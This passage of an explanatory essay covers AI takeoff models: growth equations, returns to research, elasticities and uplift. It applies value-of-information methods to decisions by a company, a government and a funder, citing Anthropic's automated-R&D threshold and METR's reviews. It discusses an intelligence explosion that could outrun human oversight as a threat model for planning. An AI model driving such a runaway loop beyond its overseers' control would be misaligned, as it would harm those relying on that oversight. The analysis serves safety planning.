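# Which quantities in AI takeoff models are most worth measuring

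## What do takeoff models calculate, and what goes into them?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating much of the research that improves AI to far exceeding human ability. Takeoff models are sets of equations that estimate how long this period would last and, in many cases, when it would begin. Takeoff has become less hypothetical. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them.

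Takeoff models describe a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and that workforce builds better AI systems. Much of the recent work confines the loop to software, meaning algorithms, data, code and training methods. A company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that slow the loop: discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, experiments need computing power and data, some research tasks are hard to automate, and some steps, such as long training runs, take time. Whether the loop overcomes these frictions depends on the size of each effect, so forecasters model it with equations.

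### Distance, speed and milestones

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, contains an early model that shows the basic calculation. The report defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them. Davidson estimated how much "effective compute" would have to increase between those two points, then divided that by how fast it would grow. The required increase was a factor of about 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. With human investment alone, effective compute would grow by an average of half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff would last eight years. Letting AI take over part of the research cut this to five years, and allowing for uncertainty in the inputs brought the median down to about three.

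Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Software is more efficient when better algorithms reach the same capability with less computation. In Davidson's example, one arithmetic operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, so a company that had also bought five times as much computing power would have fifty times the effective compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the computation needed to train a model that matches the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

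The measure is convenient but somewhat imprecise. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, acknowledges in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that "the same capability" has no meaning until someone picks a test of capability. Different tests can give different rates of progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for very large training runs than for small ones. If so, multiplying software gains by computing power does not accurately give their combined effect.

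The AI Futures Project defines stages of takeoff by whether a company would rather lose its human staff or its AI. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places the first milestone, the Automated Coder, at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that the company would rather keep than all its human researchers. The two milestones differ largely in research taste, which is skill at choosing, designing and interpreting experiments. Because both describe hypothetical choices, they can be reached without any layoffs, and benchmark scores can't determine when they are reached. Forecasters therefore also need to assume how much effective compute each milestone takes.

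### The growth equation

Thomas Kwa set out a deliberately small model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The model has eight parameters, against 33 in the AI Futures Project's own model, which it simplifies. Kwa regards it as a model of when automation arrives and leaves out the later stage in which AI research taste passes the human level. The growth equation at its centre is nonetheless the one that most takeoff models share in some form:

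S′ = L^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

Here S is software efficiency, S′ is the rate at which it improves, L is research labour and C is computing power.

The exponent α measures how much research output rises with extra labour. Doubling the staff multiplies output by 2^α, so if α is 0.5, twice as many people produce about 1.4 times as much research. Output less than doubles because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent ζ is the equivalent for computing power.

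Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate of software, L^α × C^ζ × S^(−β), where β is the difficulty exponent. If β were zero, a fixed staff with fixed computers would improve software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the same staff and computers produce only half the percentage growth once software is four times as efficient, so keeping growth steady takes ever more input. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

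AI enters through the labour term, L, which Kwa replaces with L/(1−f), where f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. If AI does half the tasks, the human staff can all work on the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many people. As effective compute, C × S, grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve. This creates a feedback loop in which better software automates more tasks, which frees labour to improve the software further. The steepness of the curve is also an input. In Kwa's range, going from 50% to 73% automation takes an increase in effective compute of between about 4.5-fold and 67-fold.

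### When growth sustains itself

Suppose now that AI does all the research. This goes beyond Kwa's note, in which f approaches 100% without reaching it. Chan and colleagues work through the case in their supplementary material. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many equally able AI researchers, so labour grows in proportion to S. Put S in place of L, keep C fixed, and the equation becomes:

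S′ ∝ S^α × S^(1−β) = S^(1−β+α)

Dividing by S again gives a growth rate proportional to S^(α−β). With no new chips or people, the growth rate rises as software improves if α is larger than β, and falls if α is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues call the first case a self-sustaining acceleration.

The condition is usually stated as r > 1, where r = α/β is the returns to research. If labour grows steadily while compute stays fixed, software efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as labour, so each doubling of labour produces r doublings of efficiency. Under full automation, those r doublings of efficiency become r doublings of labour, so when r exceeds 1, each doubling of labour leads to more than one further doubling.

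Changing one exponent, while staying well within the range that forecasters consider plausible, can determine whether growth speeds up or slows down. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is 1.25, and each doubling of software efficiency takes 93% as long as the one before. If β is instead 0.7, r is 0.71, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. After ten doublings at that rate, the next one takes four times as long as the first.

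The ratio r determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down. How quickly it does so depends on the difference α − β, because S enters the growth rate raised to that power. In the gentle case above, the difference is 0.1, and software would have to improve ten-billion-fold before progress was ten times as fast. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, that would take about five years. Chan and colleagues give an example with a difference of 0.39 and the same first doubling time. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after roughly 17 months.

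The value α = 0.5 is only an illustration. The ranges in Kwa's note for METR imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35 and a β between 0.3 and 1, so even full automation would give an r above 1 only if α were near the top of its range and β near the bottom. Without full automation, the loop never sustains itself on Kwa's numbers, because a 1% improvement in software adds at most 0.67% to effective labour and so at most 0.23% to research output, while the difficulty exponent takes away at least 0.3%. The model's median run still reaches 99% automation of AI research around 2032 without a self-sustaining acceleration, because Kwa also assumes that staff and computing power grow from outside the loop.

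The derivation also generously assumes that more efficient software is as good as more researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that published estimates of r for AI research use the efficiency of training a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of running one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that if quantity could always replace quality, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli replaces the single condition with two. AI has to become cheaper to run fast enough, and it has to take on new kinds of research task fast enough. Faster progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other.

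The equation also leaves out time, because it treats every improvement as feeding back immediately. When r is above 1, it implies that growth goes to infinity at a definite date. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this would require the time round the loop to shrink towards zero. If that time is fixed, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot go to infinity at a definite date. Training runs can currently take three months or more, so the delay matters in practice. When the AI Futures Project began to simulate the training run explicitly, its takeoff forecasts became somewhat slower, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

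### Two elasticities

Discussions of whether computing power will hold back research often refer to "the compute elasticity", which can mean two things. One is the output elasticity of compute, the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in compute with other inputs unchanged. In the growth equation, this is ζ, and the output elasticity of labour is α. The other is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, labour and compute are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At very high values of σ, either input can readily replace the other.

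Kwa's equation includes ζ but assumes a value for σ. It multiplies powers of L and C, a form economists call Cobb–Douglas, which fixes σ at 1. Other models use a more general formula in which σ can vary. The table shows an illustrative calculation with that formula, giving labour and compute equal weight and holding compute fixed while labour grows.

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Output from 1% more labour | Output from 100 times the labour | Output from unlimited labour |
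|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | +0.5% | 10 times | no ceiling |
| 0.87 | +0.5% | 6.8 times | about 100 times |
| 0.5 | +0.5% | 2 times | 2 times |

The second column is the same in every row. A company that hired a few more researchers and measured the effect could therefore learn the output elasticity of labour quite precisely and still have no idea which row it was in. The row matters in a takeoff, because labour then grows a hundredfold and compute does not.

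The middle row is the AI Futures Project's central setting. Kwa argues in the note for METR that the choice between that setting and Cobb–Douglas makes little difference, since the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the years that matter. The table supports this for those two rows, but the claim would not hold if the true σ were near 0.5. When σ is below 1, α is also no longer constant. As labour outgrows compute, the output elasticity of labour falls, and an r that starts above 1 can drop below 1. Cunningham and colleagues use "growth spurts" for accelerations that end when something else becomes the bottleneck.

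The same term can also mean different things in different models. Several authors, including Tadepalli, use σ for substitution between research tasks, which is a separate quantity from substitution between labour and compute. "Compute" can mean the computing power used to test research ideas (experiment compute), to train the main models, or to run AI researchers. Kwa uses a single C for all three. Tadepalli includes only the compute for running AI researchers, so the result has no bearing on whether a shortage of experiments would stop a takeoff.

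### Uplift and acceleration

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the work of engineers or researchers. Acceleration is the factor by which overall AI progress runs faster than its historical rate. The growth equation shows why these two quantities, which are easy to confuse, should be kept separate.

Kwa's range for the share of automated tasks in January 2026 implies an uplift between 1.33 and 2. An uplift of 2 doubles effective labour, which multiplies research output by 2^α, a gain of between 7% and 27% on Kwa's values for α. Overall progress also includes growth in computing power, which the uplift does not affect. If software efficiency would grow fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold without AI help, close to the rates Kwa uses for the present, then an uplift of 2 would make effective compute grow between 4% and 17% faster.

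Even that gain would fade if the uplift stayed at 2. Software would improve sooner, but further improvements would also become difficult sooner, so the growth rate would drift back towards what growth in the inputs can support. The acceleration would last only if the uplift kept rising. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish how much more productive people are with AI than without it, which surveys report, from how much research effort one further step in AI capability adds, which the feedback loop depends on.

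The AI Futures Project therefore now extrapolates the rate of increase. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, includes a simple method with three inputs. The median guesses of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, are that coding uplift is 2 today, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives the spring of 2028. The starting figure is uncertain. Kokotajlo based it on several pieces of evidence, including a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 and a staff survey at the AI company Anthropic that averaged 4.

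### From guesses to a forecast

Forecasters need a number for every input to these models, but most inputs have no good measurement. They usually handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation. They give each input a probability distribution, draw a random value from each distribution, and run the model. They repeat the draw and the run thousands of times, and the spread of results is the forecast. In Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, takeoff lasted under 0.8 years in 10% of runs, under 2.9 years in half of them, and over 12.5 years in another 10%.

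Tadepalli's recent model has six inputs, including the growth of research staff and the rate at which AI becomes more efficient at a fixed task. A self-sustaining acceleration requires two figures to exceed 1 at the same time. With every input at its central value, they are 3.45 and 1.07, so a forecaster who used only the best guesses would have reported that the acceleration happens. But across 200,000 draws, both conditions held in 49%, and the lower of the two figures had a median of 0.99. Tadepalli adds that 49% is a share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and should not be taken as the probability of the acceleration.

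The warning applies more widely, because the distributions are often guesses too. Kwa describes the inputs to the METR model as "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. Each has a triangular distribution, which needs only a lowest value, a highest value and a peak. Some inputs, such as the near-term growth of computing power, are backed by data. Others, such as β, have ranges wide enough to cover most proposed values. Kwa also draws the underlying inputs independently, so if a common cause pushes two of them in the same direction, the simulation will produce extreme values of both at the wrong rate.

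Forecasters then adjust the output by hand, so published forecasts depend on their judgment as well as on the model. Davidson shifted the percentiles by eye to allow for delays in deployment and for sudden jumps that the model could not represent. In the August 2026 update, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because they thought it was overconfident. Better data on an input would narrow its distribution but might hardly change the forecast. In Kwa's model, the date of 99% automation depends mostly on β and on how quickly capability turns into automation, and the other inputs have modest effects.

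## How can one put a number on the worth of knowing something?

Decision analysts measure the worth of information by how much they expect it to improve a choice. Learning that the difficulty exponent β is 0.4 rather than 0.7 could move a takeoff forecast by years, but it would be worth nothing to someone who would act the same way in either case.

Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, give an example from Switzerland, where experts compared three possible sites for storing nuclear waste underground. One criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. A geological factor can greatly change that probability without changing which site is best, for instance by speeding up erosion at all three. Further research should go to a factor that might change which site is best, even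 if it affects the probability less.

*Value of Information* (Jackson, Presanis and colleagues, 2017) traces the main concepts to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard introduced these concepts into decision analysis in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Health economists have since used them widely to decide which medical uncertainties deserve more research.

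### One choice, two unknowns

In an invented example with round numbers, a government must decide today whether to prepare for a very fast takeoff. Preparing means a loss of 30, in whatever unit the government uses for gains and losses, and takes so long that the government must start now or not at all.

Quantity A is the time until AI fully automates AI research. The government gives a probability of 0.4 to one year and 0.6 to five years. Quantity B is whether r, the returns to research, is above or below 1, which the government considers equally likely. Superintelligence follows full automation after one year if r is above 1 and after 11 years if r is below 1. A and B are independent, so learning one would not change the government's estimate of the other.

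An unprepared government suffers a harm of 100 if automation comes in one year and r is above 1. In the other three cases, it has enough time to adapt.

| Full automation | r | Probability | Superintelligence | Cost of waiting | Cost of preparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | above 1 | 0.2 | year 2 | 100 | 30 |
| 1 year | below 1 | 0.2 | year 12 | 0 | 30 |
| 5 years | above 1 | 0.3 | year 6 | 0 | 30 |
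| 5 years | below 1 | 0.3 | year 16 | 0 | 30 |

Waiting costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average, and preparing costs 30 for certain. The government is risk-neutral, meaning it compares options by average cost, so it waits. Information can help only if it leads the government to prepare in some cases.

### Learning everything, and learning one thing

The expected value of perfect information, or EVPI, is the average gain from learning every unknown quantity before choosing. In symbols:

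EVPI = minᵢ E[L(i, X)] − E[minᵢ L(i, X)]

X stands for all the unknown quantities, L(i, X) is the loss from option i, and E is the average over the possible values of X. In the first term, the decider picks the one option with the lowest average loss. In the second, the decider sees X and then picks the option with the lowest loss for that value.

With perfect information, the government would prepare in the one harmful case and wait in the others. Its average cost would be 0.2 × 30 = 6 instead of 20, so the EVPI is 14. This is also the most a risk-neutral decision-maker would pay for perfect information (Goda, 2018, *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information*).

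Research seldom settles every question at once. The expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI, is the average gain from learning one quantity, or one group of quantities, exactly while the rest stay uncertain:

EVPPI(A) = minᵢ E[L(i, X)] − E[minᵢ E[L(i, X) | A]]

The inner average covers what the decider still does not know after learning A, and the outer average covers the possible values of A.

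Suppose the government learns A. If automation is five years away, waiting costs nothing. If it is one year away, waiting costs 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average, so the government prepares at a cost of 30. Its average cost is then 0.4 × 30 = 12, and the EVPPI of A is 20 − 12 = 8.

Suppose it learns B instead. If r is below 1, waiting again costs nothing. If r is above 1, waiting costs 0.4 × 100 = 40 on average, so the government prepares. The average cost is 0.5 × 30 = 15, and the EVPPI of B is 5.

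Knowing either fact would warn the government every time the harm was coming, but the two facts differ in how often they cause false alarms. If the government knew only when automation would arrive, it would prepare needlessly when automation came early but r was below 1, which has a probability of 0.2. If it knew only whether r was above 1, it would prepare needlessly when r was above 1 but automation took five years, which has a probability of 0.3. Each false alarm costs 30, so the average costs are 6 and 9. Subtracting these from 14, the value of knowing both facts, gives 8 for knowing only the timing and 5 for knowing only about r.

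The EVPPI of a quantity is the most that any study of it can be worth, because a government that knew A exactly could always add random error to match the study's precision and act on the result. A real study leaves some uncertainty, so its value, the expected value of sample information, is usually lower. A study of A that costs more than 8 is therefore not worth buying, even if it would settle the question.

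Jackson and colleagues add that this ceiling applies only if the data bear on that quantity alone. A study of how much AI speeds up research inside a company might improve estimates of both the automation date and r. The ceiling would then be the EVPPI of the pair, which in this example is the full 14.

Some of what "perfect information" covers may also be impossible to find out. Straub and colleagues give an example in which engineers choose between three systems for protecting against an extreme load. Knowing everything in advance, including the highest load that will ever occur, would be worth €2.3 million. But the load is partly a matter of chance, and knowing everything that research could reveal even in principle would be worth only €0.92 million. The date of automation is also partly unknowable today, because it depends on investments and political decisions that nobody has made yet.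 A study done now would therefore probably be worth well under the full 8.

### Why the parts do not add up to the whole

The values of learning A alone and B alone add up to 13, but learning both is worth 14, because each fact is worth more to a government that already knows the other. A government that has learned only A still suffers false alarms when r is below 1. Learning B as well would remove them and save 0.2 × 30 = 6, compared with 5 for learning B alone. If the government learns B first, B saves 5 and A then saves 9, compared with 8 for learning A alone.

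The parts can also add up to more than the whole. Straub and colleagues call this case subadditive and the opposite case superadditive, and changing a single number can move a problem from one to the other. The next table repeats the calculation for four costs of preparing, with everything else unchanged.

| Cost of preparing | Best choice without information | EVPPI of A | EVPPI of B | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
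| 15 | prepare | 9 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 30 | wait | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| 45 | wait | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| 60 | wait | 0 | 0 | 8 |

At a cost of 15, the government would prepare if it learned nothing more, so information helps by letting it cancel. Learning that automation will come late is enough reason to cancel, and so is learning that r is below 1. When both are true, the second finding doesn't change the decision, so adding their separate values counts the same saving twice.

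If preparing costs 60, neither fact alone justifies it, because the average harm is only 50 after bad news about A and 40 after bad news about B. If the news about both is bad, the harm is certain and the government prepares. Someone who assessed the two quantities separately would conclude that neither was worth measuring, although measuring both would be worth 8. Chávez and Henrion point out in *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) that such interactions make it hard to calculate the value of information one quantity at a time. Analysts of takeoff models should therefore also value groups of inputs together, especially pairs such as α and β that affect the result through their ratio.

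### Can free information do harm?

None of the values in the table is negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected result of a rational person's choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes earlier forms of the idea in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

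A person who chooses now averages each option's losses over all the possible findings, then picks the option with the lowest average. A person who learns first picks the best option for each finding, and the losses from those choices are then averaged. Learning first cannot give a higher average loss, because the person can choose a different option for each finding but can also choose the same one every time.

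Without information about r, the government can either wait, at an average cost of 20, or prepare, at an average cost of 30. Learning whether r is above 1 adds two more plans. The government could prepare only if r is above 1, which costs 15 on average, or only if r is below 1, which costs 35. The two original plans remain available, so the best of the four must cost 20 or less. The gain from learning this is zero if the same option is best whatever the finding.

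The theorem concerns averages, so true information can still make things worse in a particular case. If the government learns that r is above 1 and prepares, it ends up 70 better off when automation comes in one year and 30 worse off when automation takes five. The first outcome has a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.3. Learning B therefore hurts more often than it helps, but it is still worth 0.2 × 70 − 0.3 × 30 = 5 on average.

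In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the proof's assumptions. One is that observing something must not change it. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed, but lights it to make sure it works, which uses it up. The decider must also expect to revise their probabilities correctly after the finding and then choose the best option. The proof's guarantee would not cover a government that expected to panic at bad news or ignore it.

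*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not generalise to people with imprecise beliefs, under plausible theories of how such people should decide. This matters for takeoff, where a careful person might say only that the probability of r exceeding 1 is between 0.3 and 0.6. The theorem also covers only a single decision-maker, and information can be harmful when rivals react to it.

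### What sensitivity measures leave out

Modellers usually look for important inputs with a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. The simplest method changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. Analysts often draw the results as a tornado diagram, which has a horizontal bar for each input, with the longest at the top. If the output is the date of superintelligence, moving r from one side of 1 to the other shifts that date by ten years, while moving the automation date between its two values shifts it by four, so r gets the longer bar.

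Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, take account of probabilities as well. The first-order index of an input is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned that input. With T as the date of superintelligence:

S(B) = Var(E[T | B]) / Var(T)

The expected date is year 4.4 if r is above 1 and year 14.4 if it is below. Those two values are equally likely and ten years apart, so their variance is 5² = 25. The automation date adds a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 × 4² = 3.84. B therefore accounts for 25 of the total 28.84, or 87% of the variance, and A for the other 13%.

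Both methods rank B far above A, yet learning A is worth 8 to the government and learning B only 5. Most of the ten-year swing doesn't affect what the government should do. If an r below 1 meant a delay of 21 years instead of 11, B's share of the variance would rise to 96%, but learning B would still be worth 5. Oakley (2009), in *Decision-theoretic sensitivity analysis for complex computer models*, objects more generally that uncertainty about an output, as measured by variance, may differ from uncertainty about the best decision. Chávez and Henrion note that an input can be strongly correlated with the output without ever affecting the choice. B is such an input when preparing costs 45, because learning it alone is then worth nothing.

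Analysing the harm from waiting instead of the date does help, because A then ranks first, as it should. A alone accounts for 37.5% of the variance in harm, B alone for 25%, and their interaction for the remaining 37.5%, since the harm requires both. But these percentages are the same whether preparing costs 15 or 60, while the information values change completely. Changing one input at a time works even worse. If the starting point is automation in five years and an r below 1, changing either input alone leaves the harm at zero, so both appear irrelevant.

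Variance shares are the right measure for one decision, in which a forecaster must publish a single date for superintelligence and is penalized by the square of the error in years. The best answer is the average, year 9.4, and the expected penalty is the variance, 28.84. Learning B would cut the expected penalty by 25, and learning A would cut it by 3.84. Straub and colleagues show that the first-order Sobol index always equals EVPPI divided by EVPI under this kind of penalty. The usual sensitivity analysis of a takeoff model therefore identifies what a forecaster most needs to know to be accurate, which may differ from what a government or company needs to know to act.

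Another family of measures does look at the choice, by estimating the probability that learning an input would change it. In the government's case, that probability is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so B again comes out ahead. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, object that such measures ignore how much the change is worth, which is often little, and can therefore greatly exaggerate how sensitive a decision is. Their second paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999), gives a formula that combines the two:

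EVPPI = probability that the choice changes × average gain when it does

For A, this is 0.4 × 20 = 8, because a loss of 30 from preparing replaces an expected harm of 50. For B, it is 0.5 × 10 = 5. In the engineers' choice between protection systems, too, the quantity less likely to change the choice is worth more. Learning the typical size of the load would change the choice 37% of the time and is worth €336,000. Learning the strength of the cheapest system would change it 36% of the time and is worth €459,000, even though the engineers would not choose that system on what they know now.

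Felli and Hazen also tested the difference on a published medical decision about how to treat a throat cancer. The original analysts had recommended surgery followed by radiation, which gave an expected 108 weeks of survival, adjusted for quality of life. Using conventional methods, they judged the recommendation sensitive to five inputs, including the risk of dying in surgery. Felli and Hazen calculated that knowing any one of the five was worth at most 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The input most worth knowing was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which was not among the five. The exact figures are uncertain because Felli and Hazen had to infer the probability distributions from ranges and remarks in the original article, but they report that conventional methods generally overstate how sensitive decisions are to their inputs.

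The conventional measures do not always mislead. In a version of the protection problem where the engineers can choose any strength they like, Straub and colleagues find that Sobol indices and information values rank the three uncertain inputs in the same order. A modeller can also calculate a variance share without knowing who will use the forecast or what they stand to lose, and the result is easy to interpret. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2015), in *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value*, suggest that health economists were slow to adopt information values partly because these have no upper limit, which makes them harder to interpret than a percentage.

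The value of information also depends on the starting beliefs. If the government thought that r had a 30% chance of exceeding 1, rather than 50%, the average harm after news of early automation would be 30, exactly the cost of preparing. Learning A would then be worth nothing and learning B would be worth 3, so the ranking would reverse again. An analyst choosing which quantity to measure therefore has to repeat the calculation for a range of starting beliefs and costs of acting.

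## Which decisions would better measurements serve?

Whether a quantity is worth measuring depends on who will use the result, what they can do with it and how soon they must decide. The table compares three decisions that takeoff forecasts could inform.

| | Company | Government | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Has our AI crossed a safety threshold? | Should we slow or pause frontier AI development? | Should we fund safety work that pays off soon or late? |
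| Cost of acting too early | needless security work and outside review, perhaps delay | lost benefits, and ground lost to countries that carry on | quick projects displace better slow ones |
| Cost of acting too late | dangerous models with too little protection | a takeoff that outruns oversight | slow projects finish after they could have helped |
| Deadline | the next risk report, due every three to six months | the dangerous stage, minus the time needed to pass and enforce a rule | the next round of grants |
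| Most useful to know | today's pace of progress compared with the past | time to full automation, and the speed of takeoff after it | time until AI does the research |

### A company at a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also treat it as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

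Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as the earlier rate would give in two. If effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, it would now have to grow 81-fold a year. Anthropic warns that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. The company therefore needs good estimates of the earlier rates as well as the current one. If it calculates an acceleration of 1.97 but has overestimated the earlier rate by 10%, the true figure is about 2.2.

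Anthropic revised the definition in July 2026 to settle a hard case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by the same amount, so overall progress stays steady. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the steady trend might continue. A study showing that AI contributes a lot to research would therefore not be enough without evidence that overall progress had doubled. Anthropic does not need to know exactly how much of the progress is due to AI, since a plausible case is enough.

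Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. At that stage, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and its public version omits important information, Anthropic must also get an outside review of the report.

Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations. One is that it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The other is that it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can show its own risks are contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. An earlier version of the policy required Anthropic to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing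 development* reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge partly because competitors might not stop. Evidence about competitors may therefore be as useful for deciding whether to delay as a better estimate of Anthropic's own pace.

### How close was the estimate?

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold, though according to SiliconANGLE it was less confident of this than before. The private version of the report put the company even closer to the threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which reviewed the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97,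 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls an early warning threshold. METR's objection to the previous report, from February, was that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

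Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on either November document, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra bases this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the review. Cotra also notes that Anthropic warned in its filing for a public sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

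The review came out 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the next one could already have been due by then. A measurement that takes this long can improve the next decision, but it comes too late for decisions about the models it covers.

### Why information is worth most near the line

Kuwayama and Aldy (2022) explain the principle in *Value of Science 203* with the example of a farmer whose crop is worth $50,000. Harvesting it all today costs $10,000 and leaves $40,000. Spreading the work over two days costs $5,000 and leaves $45,000, but heavy rain tomorrow would ruin the second half and leave $22,500.

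The two plans are equally good on average if the chance of rain is about 22%. A perfect weather forecast is worth the most at that point, about $3,900. If the farmer thinks the chance of rain is 5%, the forecast is worth $875, because it will probably confirm the plan to wait. If the farmer is certain either way, the forecast is worth nothing, even if the farmer is wrong.

The same reasoning applies to a company estimating its acceleration. Suppose its estimates have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the true figure is within 0.4 of the estimate about two-thirds of the time. Wrongly declaring the threshold crossed causes a loss of 1 unit. The table gives the value of learning the true figure if missing a real crossing causes the same loss, and if it causes four times as much. The error and the losses are illustrative, because Anthropic has not quantified them.

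| Estimated acceleration | Chance that the true figure is above 2 | Value of knowing it, if a miss costs 1 | Value of knowing it, if a miss costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 11% | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 1.66 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 1.97 | 47% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2.5 | 89% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 3.0 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If missing the crossing and raising a false alarm are equally bad, better information is worth most when the estimate is 2. If a miss is four times as bad, the information is worth most at about 1.66, because the company should act once the chance of having crossed exceeds 20%. At an estimate of 1.97, such a company should already be treating the threshold as crossed, so a better measurement could help only by revealing a false alarm. A company that is more worried about a miss should therefore spend most on measurement well before its best estimate reaches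 the official threshold.

### A government that could pause development

A government has more drastic options than a company, and its choice among them depends more on what happens next than on the exact pace of AI progress today. In September 2026, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown would want to know when AI will fully automate AI research and whether progress would then speed up, so r matters to it.

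It also needs to know how well a pause would work. Suppose the harm is again 100 and pausing causes a loss of 30, as preparing did in the earlier example, but a pause prevents only a fraction k of the harm. The total loss with a pause is then 30, plus 100 × (1 − k) if the harm is coming.

Suppose also that the government now puts the chance of the harm at 40%. Finding out in advance whether the harm is coming is worth 18 if a pause would prevent all of it, and 8 if a pause would prevent half. If a pause would prevent only a quarter, the information is worth nothing, because even if the government were certain the harm was coming, pausing would cost 30 to avoid a harm of 25.

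The fraction k depends largely on whether other countries would also stop and whether anyone could check that they had. A government that has no way to enforce a pause might therefore do better to study enforcement first, since even a perfect measurement of r might not change its decision.

The deadline also limits which studies can help. If a study takes nine months and a law takes another year, the study can't help when the dangerous stage is less than 21 months away. A temporary slowdown can be worthwhile partly because it gives the government time to measure before choosing a policy that is harder to reverse.

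### A funder with more than one project

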